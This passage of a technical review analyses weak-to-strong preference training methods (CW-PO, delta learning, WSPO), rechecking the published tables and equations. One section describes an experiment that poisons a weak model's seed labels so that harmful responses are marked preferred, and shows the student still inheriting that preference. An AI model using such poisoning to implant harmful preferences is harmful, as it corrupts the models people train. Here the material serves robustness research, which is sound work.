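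|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Random | Weak | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | Weak | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Selected | Weak | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Random | Correct | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Selected | Correct | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

For the 1.7B student, easier puzzles explain 2.7 of the 3.3 points that selection gained over random weak labels. For the 4B student, they explain 2.7 of 8.4 points. For the two larger students, matching the difficulty made the results slightly worse.

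Selection did more than provide cleaner labels for the 14B student. In the last two rows, where all the labels are correct, this student scored 3.7 points higher when trained on the selected puzzles, while the difference for the 4B and 8B students was within about a point. Difficulty does not explain the 14B student's gain, since easier puzzles alone did not help it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the selected puzzles push the student's parameters in more consistent directions, which may be part of the reason.

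Preference pairs have no difficulty rating, but the gap in gold reward between the two responses could serve as one. The weak model's confidence would not work, because matching pairs on it would largely reproduce the filter. The test with correct labels would be easy to run on HH-RLHF, which already has human labels for every pair.

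## Weighting preference pairs by the weak model's confidence

Afzali and colleagues' confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO) keeps every preference pair and multiplies its loss by a weight that rises with the weak model's confidence, whereas a filter drops doubtful pairs and weights the rest equally. In their main experiments, students trained with CW-PO scored about 3 points higher on average than students trained on unweighted weak labels or on human labels.

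However, the unweighted students also learned from a less accurate weak model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. Other results in the paper allow a rough comparison with the same weak model, but whether the weights help is still unclear.

### From score gaps to weights

Afzali and colleagues train the weak model on the seed labels as a scalar-output annotator, then have it score both responses in each new pair. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one. If *d* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the pair's weight is

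$$C = 2\big(\sigma(d) - 0.5\big)$$

The sigmoid σ(*d*) is the weak model's probability *q* that it picked the better response, so *C* equals 2*q* − 1, the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong.

| Score gap *d* | Weak model's probability *q* | Weight *C* |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

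CW-DPO, the version for DPO, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = -C \log \sigma(h)$$

where *h* is again the student's margin in implicit reward. Afzali and colleagues also apply the weight to IPO and rDPO. The same factor scales the gradient in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), where it brings the gradient close to zero for pairs whose two responses are about equally good.

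CW-PO doesn't require a threshold, but its weights depend on how spread out the weak model's scores are. If longer training doubled every gap, pairs with gaps of 0.5 and 2 would move to 1 and 4, and their weights would rise to 0.46 and 0.96. The clearer pair would then count about twice as much as the doubtful one, compared with three times before. Afzali and colleagues call *C* well calibrated, but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1 and do not report how often the weak model is right at each level of confidence.

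### Slower learning on doubtful pairs

For DPO, the weight changes how fast the student learns from a pair but does not tell it when to stop. With *p* = σ(*h*) as the student's probability for the recorded preference, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}}}{\partial h} = C\,(p - 1)$$

Unless *C* is zero, this is zero only at *p* = 1. Under cDPO with ε = 1 − *q*, training instead stops when the student is as confident as the weak model. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the student towards the chosen response for score gaps of 0.5 and 2.

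| Student's margin *h* | CW-DPO, gap 0.5 | cDPO, gap 0.5 | CW-DPO, gap 2 | cDPO, gap 2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.029 | −0.258 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | −0.360 | 0.014 | −0.101 |

The two losses start with identical gradients because *C*/2 equals *q* − 0.5. After that, cDPO holds the doubtful pair's margin at 0.5, while CW-DPO keeps raising it. If the student learned each pair independently by plain gradient descent, the doubtful pair would still reach any given margin under CW-DPO, but it would need about 3.1 times as many steps as the clear pair. The weights therefore matter most in short training runs.

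CW-IPO has a stopping point because IPO trains towards a fixed margin. But the confidence weight does not change that margin, so low-confidence and high-confidence pairs have the same target.

Work on image classifiers suggests that loss weights can lose their effect over a long training run. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected deep networks early in training but had less and less effect in later epochs if the network could separate the training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that the weights affect how fast training converges but not the solution. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments and in a later test, *Understand the Effect of Importance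 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), but dropout did not.

The weights have a lasting effect when similar pairs have conflicting labels that the student can't memorize. Suppose the student can't tell two pairs apart, but they have opposite labels, with weights of 0.76 and 0.24. The student's best margin is then log(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15, which gives the label the weak model was more confident in a probability of 76 percent, compared with 50 percent without weights.

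Afzali and colleagues trained their students for five epochs, which is long for DPO. However, they used low-rank adaptation, which makes memorization harder because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. They do not report how well the students fitted the training pairs, so it is unclear whether the confidence weights still mattered by the end of training.

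### Results on three datasets

The weak models were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The students came from the same two model families and had 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and a version of UltraFeedback with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. For each dataset, 30 percent of the pairs kept their labels and were used to train the weak model, and the student trained on the other 70 percent.

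The table shows the gold reward accuracy (the percentage of wins over an SFT model) of the largest student in each family, averaged over the three datasets.

| Student | Loss | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | CW-PO |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| OPT-13B | DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B | IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B | rDPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
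| Qwen2.5-14B | IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | rDPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

CW-PO beat unweighted weak labels in 16 of the 18 comparisons behind these averages and beat human labels in 17. Afzali and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 5.2 percent over unweighted labels, or 3.4 percentage points. With ordinary DPO, the gain was only 1.6 points. On HH-RLHF, the Qwen2.5-14B student scored 80.6 percent when trained with CW-DPO and 81.4 percent with unweighted labels.

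The largest gain came from OPT-13B on Reddit summaries with rDPO, where the score rose from 47.7 to 61.4 percent. A score of 47.7 percent means that preference training on unweighted labels had made the student slightly worse than the SFT model. This may be because Afzali and colleagues ran rDPO with an assumed error rate of 10 percent, which was probably far too low for the weak model's unweighted labels.

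Each result comes from a single run. The Qwen2.5-14B scores on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test prompts and a standard error of about 2 points per score. An appendix gives standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 5 points, but these come from splitting the test prompts into three groups, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Most of the individual differences between CW-PO and the unweighted baseline are therefore weak evidence, though CW-PO would be unlikely to win 16 of 18 comparisons if it were no better overall.

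CW-DPO also improved results with other data and models, but the gains were smaller. When the weak model and student came from different families, CW-DPO beat unweighted labels in seven of nine comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points. On questions and answers from four Reddit forums, where people had written all the responses, the average gain was 0.8 points.

Afzali and colleagues also note that the benefit shrinks as the student grows. These are the differences in points between CW-DPO and unweighted weak labels, with the students ordered by size:

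| Data | Student family | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| HH-RLHF | OPT | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Reddit summaries | OPT | 14.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The gain from weighting shrinks as the student gets larger in three of the four rows, the exception being OPT on HH-RLHF. The proposed explanation is that larger students start from better SFT models, which leaves less room for improvement. This doesn't fit the Qwen2.5 results on HH-RLHF, where the unweighted student's score rose with size from 55.8 to 81.4 percent, so the larger students evidently had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps larger students need less guidance from the labels, in which case improving the labels would help them less. That would be a problem for a method meant to supervise models much stronger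 than the supervisor. With IPO and rDPO, though, Qwen2.5-14B still gained about 3 points.

### Holding the weak model fixed

The unweighted baseline uses the same kind of annotator as Tao and Li. On HH-RLHF, this annotator's agreement with people was about eleven percentage points lower than that of the scalar-output annotator used in CW-PO. The comparison therefore changes both the labels and the weights. Isolating the effect of the weights would require a third student, trained on the scalar annotator's labels without weights.

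An appendix appears to report results for this student. Before introducing CW-PO, Afzali and colleagues tested filters that keep only the most confident pairs, and they included a setting that keeps every pair. They describe this setting as using the weak model directly for annotation, and the training they describe for that model matches that of the scalar annotator. Across two students and three datasets (harmlessness, helpfulness and both together), keeping every pair scored 4.0 to 18.5 points lower than CW-DPO. The average difference was 8.5 points, more than twice the gain in the main results.

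That would be strong evidence for weighting if the two sets of results were comparable, but the scores for human labels don't match. Both sets include students trained on human labels for the combined HH-RLHF data:

| Student | Set of results | Human labels | All weak labels | Top 30% | CW-DPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| OPT-1.3B | Filtering appendix | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.7 | – |
| OPT-1.3B | Main results | 71.5 | – | – | 69.9 |
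| Qwen2.5-7B | Filtering appendix | 61.8 | 63.2 | 71.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Main results | 71.1 | – | – | 75.2 |

Human labels scored lower in the appendix, by 7.1 points for OPT-1.3B and 9.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Afzali and colleagues do not explain the difference. It could come from the test prompts, the SFT models or the training settings.

One way to adjust for this is to compare each method with the human labels in its own set. By that measure, training on all the weak labels without weights gained 1.5 points for OPT-1.3B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, while CW-DPO lost 1.6 points for OPT-1.3B and gained 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. After this adjustment, weighting lowered the OPT student's score by 3.1 points and raised the Qwen student's by 2.7, for an average effect of about zero. Each estimate combines four scores from single runs, so its standard error is around 4 points. Weighting might well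 help, but these results don't establish that it does.

The alternative weighting functions offer a partial check, since they seem to share the same annotator. Afzali and colleagues tried four with their Qwen models:

| Function | Weight at gap 0.5 | Weight at gap 2 | Weight at gap 5 | Average score (%) |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2(σ(*d*) − 0.5), used in CW-PO | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 72.7 |
| σ(*d*) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 69.4 |
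| min(*d*, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.4 |
| min(0.2*d*, 1) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 70.1 |

The second function is closest to unweighted training. Its weights never fall below 0.5, so no pair counts more than twice as much as another. CW-PO's function beat it by 3.3 points, which suggests that reducing the influence of low-confidence pairs helps.

The third function also gives almost no weight to the most doubtful pairs, yet it scored lowest. For gaps up to 1, it gives pairs roughly twice the weight that CW-PO's function does. AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in scale, so the two functions differ mainly in how they treat pairs with larger gaps. A 4.3-point difference seems large for that, so either the ranking of fairly confident pairs matters more than expected, or single runs vary by several points. The main results use these same scores for CW-PO's function, so they are slightly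 too favourable if Afzali and colleagues chose the function because it scored best here.

This experiment also casts doubt on the appendix. Training with the mild second function scored 69.4 percent on average, while training the same pair of models on all the weak labels without weights scored 60.8 percent. The gap on helpfulness was 15.5 points. Weights that vary by no more than a factor of two are unlikely to have produced such a large improvement.

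Another experiment kept the weighting but used an annotator that read both responses together instead of scoring them separately. With a Qwen2.5-7B student, CW-DPO averaged 66.9 percent over HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries with this annotator, compared with 69.8 percent with the usual scalar annotator. Unweighted labels from the baseline's annotator gave 66.1 percent, so changing the annotator removed most of the gain. How a weak model produces its scores seems to matter at least as much as whether the loss uses them as weights.

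### Weighting and filtering

Afzali and colleagues report that CW-DPO consistently beats the best filter. The scores in percent were:

| Student | Data | Top 30% | Top 40% | CW-DPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 72.3 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 70.1 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 70.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 58.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
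| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

CW-DPO beats the better filter by 10.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B on helpfulness and by an average of 2.0 points in the other settings. Both methods use labels from the same scalar annotator, so this comparison looks cleaner than the one with unweighted labels.

The scores for the top 30 percent are identical to those in the filtering appendix, where human labels did much worse. Compared with human labels in the same set of results, filtering scored 3.3 points higher for OPT-1.3B on the combined data and 9.5 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B, while CW-DPO scored 1.6 points lower and 4.1 points higher, respectively. By this measure, filtering beats CW-DPO by about 5 points for both students, which reverses the published conclusion. This adjustment is also rough, but the published ranking depends on treating the two sets as equivalent.

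CW-DPO also had an advantage in training time. Every model trained for five epochs, so a student that saw only 30 percent of the pairs made less than a third as many updates as one that saw all of them.

The more practical argument for weighting is that it needs no cut-off. The best cut-off for filtering varied with the data and the student, and a poor choice could hurt performance considerably. On helpfulness, the OPT-1.3B student scored 3.8 points lower when the filter kept 40 percent of the pairs instead of 30. A researcher with no human labels to spare for validation could not easily find the right setting.

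### A different SFT model for each student

Gold reward accuracy depends on the SFT model that the trained student has to outscore. Afzali and colleagues ran SFT for each student on the responses that its labels marked as chosen, so the three kinds of student (human labels, unweighted weak labels and CW-PO) started from different SFT models.

They call the opponent "the SFT model" and, in one caption, a model's SFT baseline, which suggests that each student was compared with its own starting point. If so, equal scores don't mean equal quality, and a student that starts out worse can outscore one that ends up equally good. Suppose training raises two students to the same average reward of 2.0, but one started at 1.0 and the other at 1.3. If the difference in reward between a student and its SFT model on a single prompt has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the first student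 beats its SFT model 69 percent of the time and the second 64 percent.

Comparing students against different opponents probably favours CW-PO over human labels, because the human-chosen responses should produce a better SFT model, which is harder to beat. It may disadvantage CW-PO relative to unweighted labels, because their annotator picked responses at close to chance. Giving every student the same opponent would remove both possible biases.

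Some of the SFT models were also easy to beat. Two of the three SFT summaries that Afzali and colleagues print begin with a line in which the model describes itself as an assistant specialized in summarizing, and one of those two contains nothing else. A student that just stopped doing this would win the comparison without having learned much about which summaries people prefer.

This problem affects two other measurements in the appendices less. In the first, Afzali and colleagues directly compared Qwen2.5-7B students trained with CW-DPO and on human labels. The CW-DPO student had the higher gold reward on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets. This is good evidence that CW-DPO can match human labels, but they did not run the same test against unweighted weak labels.

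In the second, GPT-4 judged the students from the main results. CW-PO beat unweighted labels in 14 of 18 comparisons and tied in one, with an average lead of 4.6 points. According to the caption, GPT-4 compared each student with the SFT baseline, but the prompt template inserts the dataset's chosen response. If the template is accurate, all the students may have been compared with the same responses. The template also always puts the student's response first, which could shift every win rate if GPT-4 favours one position.

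The two judges sometimes give opposite results on whether training helped. For OPT-13B on HH-RLHF with DPO and human labels, gold reward accuracy was 56.9 percent and GPT-4's win rate was 43.9 percent. Different opponents could explain this, as could response length, which neither measurement controls for.

### A fifth of the labels against all of them

The best-known claim about CW-PO is that using 20 percent of the human annotations can work better than using all of them. The evidence is that CW-DPO scored 70.3 percent, while ordinary DPO scored 69.7 percent on the fully labelled data. This 0.6-point difference is smaller than the sampling error, even if Afzali and colleagues used all 3,805 test prompts from HH-RLHF.

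The score for full human labels also varies within the paper. A separate comparison, in which CW-DPO had 30 percent of the annotations, gives these results in percent:

| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-DPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
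| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-DPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons and trailed by 2 points in the other, OPT-1.3B on the combined data. Models trained on full human labels scored 71.9 and 72.7 percent on the combined data, so 70.3 percent would have been below both. The lower figure of 69.7 is the average of OPT-1.3B's harmlessness and helpfulness scores, so it may come from training on each separately. The text accompanying the claim does not name the student model.

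A fifth of the labels might do about as well as all of them simply because extra human labels made little difference here. On HH-RLHF, going from 70 to 100 percent of the human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On Reddit summaries, the gains were 0.5 and 2.2 points.

Afzali and colleagues ran the most important control for this claim, comparing CW-DPO with a student trained by DPO directly on the labelled seed pairs alone. Many weak-to-strong papers omit this comparison. CW-DPO did better at every share of labelled pairs they tested, which suggests that using a weak model does help.

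But with 20 percent of HH-RLHF labelled, direct DPO had roughly 14,000 training pairs, while the CW-DPO student had 57,000. The CW-DPO student trained on four times as much text and, over the same number of epochs, made four times as many updates. This is a real advantage in practice, because the weak labels made the extra pairs usable, but it leaves unclear how much of the gain came from the weak model's preferences rather than from the extra training. Training with random labels on the same 57,000 pairs would help to answer that, as would giving the direct student SFT on the extra text before DPO.

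Someone with both kinds of data would also have little reason to withhold the human labels from the student. An obvious extension would be to train the student on the human-labelled pairs at full weight and the rest at weight *C*. This would be a stronger baseline than either method alone. The project page lists the code as forthcoming, so discrepancies between the published scores are harder to resolve.

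### Confident mistakes

Confidence weights reduce the harm from a wrong label only if the weak model had low confidence in it. Afzali and colleagues print several pairs on which the weak model's label differed from the human one. In one pair, both responses are "You're welcome," so the label hardly matters, and the weight was 0.03. In another, a user wants to avoid paying taxes and both responses are irrelevant remarks about downloading something. The weight there was 0.9999, which implies an expected error rate of one in 20,000 on such cases. This looks like overconfidence, because the two responses are almost equally useless and weak models of this kind matched human labels on fewer than 70 percent of pairs overall.

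In a more systematic test, Afzali and colleagues poisoned the seed labels. They took harmlessness pairs with a large reward gap between the two responses, marked the harmful response as preferred, and mixed these pairs into the weak model's helpfulness data. As the share of poisoned pairs rose from 5 to 20 percent, a Qwen2.5-7B student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1 percent with CW-DPO and from 70.1 to 62.2 percent with unweighted labels. The smaller decline is encouraging, although the more accurate annotator may explain it. CW-DPO still passed on the harmful preference, because a weak model that has learned the wrong rule can apply it with confidence.

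Weighting also left most of the bias from unbalanced seed labels in place. Switching from 80 percent harmlessness data to 80 percent helpfulness data had moved the unweighted student's scores by more than seven points. With CW-DPO, the same switch still lowered the student's harmlessness score by 5.5 points and raised its helpfulness score by 6.6.

The weights also did not help when the student wrote new responses during training and the weak model ranked them. Online CW-DPO with Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.1 percent on HH-RLHF and 46.2 percent on Reddit summaries, about the same as the unweighted version and far below a dedicated reward model. Afzali and colleagues compare these scores with 61.3 and 56.6 percent for offline CW-DPO, but those figures match their main results for OPT-13B. Their main results for Qwen2.5-3B are 73.3 and 62.7 percent, so the real drop from offline to online training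 is probably much larger than they report.

If the weak model were appropriately less confident on unfamiliar text, its score gaps would shrink and the weights would fall. AdamW would mostly cancel this drop in overall scale, so the student would keep learning from whichever doubtful labels had the largest weights. Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the weak model as the student changes. That would require new human judgements of the student's own responses, but the method is meant to reduce the need for human labels.

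## Training on the difference between two weak models

Comparing two weak models can remove some of the mistakes that a weak model makes confidently, which confidence weights can't do. Subtracting one model from the other cancels any fault that both have to the same degree. The remaining difference points from the worse model to the better one, and this direction may be right even if the student is already better than both.

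In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) train a student to prefer a small model's responses over those of a smaller one. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) compare a small model before and after preference training and train the student to change in the same way. ConG, the method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, uses the same before-and-after comparison to generate better training examples.

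The best evidence for the idea comes from Geng and colleagues' controlled experiments, in which reversing the pairs removed the gains. The papers on all three methods also report large improvements on standard benchmarks. However, the small models used to get those benchmark results had already been aligned, sometimes with labels from much stronger models, so weak supervision alone did not produce the improvements.

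### Learning from a weak response and a weaker one

Geng and colleagues claim that a pair of responses can improve a student even if SFT on the chosen response would not. They first tested this with a property they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They trained it on responses with only two or three:

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings the student wrote |
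|--|--|--|--|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the student towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference within each pair. The last two rows show that DPO does not by itself increase the number of headings. But 81 headings is far too many. The student had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading because it had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough.

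The next experiment used pairs of answers that differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, even though those answers were no better than what it already wrote. SFT on the same answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain has no error margin and could be noise. The 1.1-point gap between the two orders is somewhat stronger evidence that the direction of the preference mattered.

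Geng and colleagues also filtered UltraFeedback to remove responses from models about as good as the students or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen responses from those pairs lowered it to 56.1. For the 3B model, the average rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO and fell to 54.0 with SFT.

This control shows that the chosen text was a poor target for imitation. But it exaggerates the contrast with DPO. Even the lowest learning rate in the SFT search was higher than the highest one for DPO, so SFT probably changed the models more. The weak text also had strong labels, because GPT-4 had scored the responses in UltraFeedback.

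### A comparison with Tülu 3

The large experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model from the openly published Tülu 3 training recipe. In the original recipe, strong models of up to 72 billion parameters write the responses and GPT-4o rates them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the responses and ratings. In their best version, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct every rejected one, with no judge. These are the averages over 11 benchmarks:

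| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average |
|--|--|--|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Training on pairs from the two weak models matched training on the original preference data. The small gap between the two students comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, since both average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. The result also held for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which reached 55.0 with the weak-model pairs and 54.8 with its original preference data.

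Qwen2.5-3B, though, was stronger than the student on the MATH benchmark. It scored 63.1 percent to the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 did not take it beyond its teacher. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a better test because it was weaker than the student on GSM8K. It scored 66.2 percent and its 0.5B partner scored 39.2, yet training on their responses raised the student from 76.0 to 79.8.

Always choosing the larger model's response worked surprisingly well as a substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched this rule's choices on 80.5 percent of the pairs from the best dataset, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

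Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models. The student generally improved more when the difference in quality was larger, up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which a larger gap made little difference. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and even SFT on responses from the 72B model helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. This comparison favours DPO somewhat, because it uses the best dataset for each chosen model. The starting model had also already gone through SFT on strong responses, so further SFT had less to add.

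Two datasets made the student worse. In each, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. DPO lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses. Since these were much better than the student's own writing, training may have taught it to avoid good answers.

The comparison with Tülu 3 is fair in most respects. Both students trained on nearly the same prompts, and the weak-model dataset was slightly smaller, with about 265,000 pairs. But the student trained on the original data was the released Tülu model, so the two runs may differ in tuning.

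Longer responses do not explain the result either, because the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The model trained on these pairs may therefore have learned partly to avoid obvious failures. Removing the repetitive responses from the pairs could test this.

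### Two teachers in two dimensions

To explain why this can work, Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is represented by a vector θ, and the vector θ* gives the correct classification. The inputs are spread equally in every direction, so a model's accuracy is 1 − (angle between θ and θ*)/180°.

Two teachers label each input, with the more accurate teacher's label as the chosen one. The student's loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

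$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where θ_c is the chosen teacher and θ_r the rejected one. This direction does not depend on the student.

Suppose the correct arrow points along the horizontal axis. The student is 30 degrees above it, at (0.87, 0.50), and the chosen teacher is 60 degrees above it, at (0.50, 0.87). The rejected teacher is 90 degrees off, pointing either up or down. In both cases it is right half the time. Adding the difference between the teachers to the student once gives:

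| Rejected teacher | Difference | Student before | Student after |
|--|--|--|--|
| (0, 1), pointing up | (0.50, −0.13) | 30°, 83.3% accurate | 15°, 91.7% accurate |
| (0, −1), pointing down | (0.50, 1.87) | 30°, 83.3% accurate | 60°, 66.7% accurate |

In the first row, the rejected teacher makes the same mistake as the student but to a greater degree, so moving away from it corrects the student. Moving only towards the chosen teacher would have left the student at 45 degrees and lowered its accuracy to 75 percent. In the second row, the rejected teacher makes the opposite mistake, so moving away from it makes the student worse. Each teacher has the same accuracy in both rows, so a gap in accuracy between the teachers does not guarantee that training on their difference will help the student.

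The general condition for improvement at the start of training is

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

Here α is the cosine of the angle between a model and θ*, *e* is the part of the model's unit arrow perpendicular to θ* (its error), and the subscript 0 marks the student. The first term measures the useful signal, and the second measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. In the example, κ is 0.18 in the first row and −0.68 in the second.

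In two dimensions, errors must point up or down, but in thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen errors are almost perpendicular, so the second term nearly vanishes. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70 and 60 percent would improve a student with 80 percent accuracy. By their formula, about 1,600 dimensions are enough, but a student with 95 percent accuracy requires about 480,000. This bound is loose, but the useful signal shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy.

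The proof assumes that a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, that every batch contains new inputs, and that training stops at the right time, although the loss has no stopping point of its own. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are random. This is the least realistic assumption for language models, because models trained on similar text from the internet tend to make similar mistakes. A shared mistake is harmless if both teachers make it equally often, but harmful if the chosen teacher makes it more often and the student is prone to it too.

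### Fitting the strong model to a weak model's change

Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO) needs only one weak model, in two versions. Zhu and colleagues align a small model, usually with DPO, and treat its implicit reward as the reward for the strong model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, w(x,y), \qquad w(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_before and π_after are the small model before and after alignment. The strong model should maximize this reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from its own reference model, now weighted by λ. The solution has the same form as in DPO, with exp(*r*/λ) as the multiplier and *Z′*(*x*) as the normalizing sum. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the strong model's own log ratio, relative to its reference model. Writing γ for λ/β and taking logarithms gives

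$$\gamma\, s(x,y) = w(x,y) - \gamma \log Z'(x)$$

Zhu and colleagues drop the last term and train the strong model to minimize the squared difference between the other two, divided by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \frac{\big(\gamma\, s(x,y) - w(x,y)\big)^2}{|y|}$$

With γ = 1, the strong model is trained to match the weak model's change in log-probability. The main experiments used γ = 0.1, which makes the target change ten times as large. If alignment raised a response's log-probability by 2 in the weak model, the target for the strong model is then an increase of 20.

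The WSPO paper justifies dropping *Z′* by arguing that it will be close to 1 if the trained model is a valid probability distribution. But *Z′* depends only on the weak models, the strong reference model and γ, so training can't change it. Suppose the strong reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and alignment multiplied the weak model's probabilities for them by 1.2 and 0.8. With γ = 0.1, these ratios are raised to the tenth power, which gives 6.19 and 0.11, so *Z′* is 3.15. Without *Z′*, the target probability for the first response is 0.5 × 6.19, or 3.1, which is impossible. Long responses have such small probabilities that their targets stay below 1, but those targets are still too high. DPO avoids this problem because its normalizing sum cancels between two responses to the same prompt, whereas WSPO trains on one response at a time.

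The method nevertheless performed well. Zhu and colleagues used UltraFeedback to align the small models (Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B) and trained the strong models with either WSPO or ordinary DPO. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and these are the win rates in percent:

| Strong model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | WSPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen2-7B-Base after SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
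| Qwen2-7B-Base after SFT | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 5.7 | 8.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Base after SFT | Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 28.3 | 28.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 37.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
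| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 38.3 | 41.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

The DPO baseline is fair in that it trains the strong model directly on the same preference labels. The two methods also require roughly comparable computation. WSPO requires aligning a small model and running both versions of it during training, but the strong model processes one response per prompt instead of the two that DPO needs.

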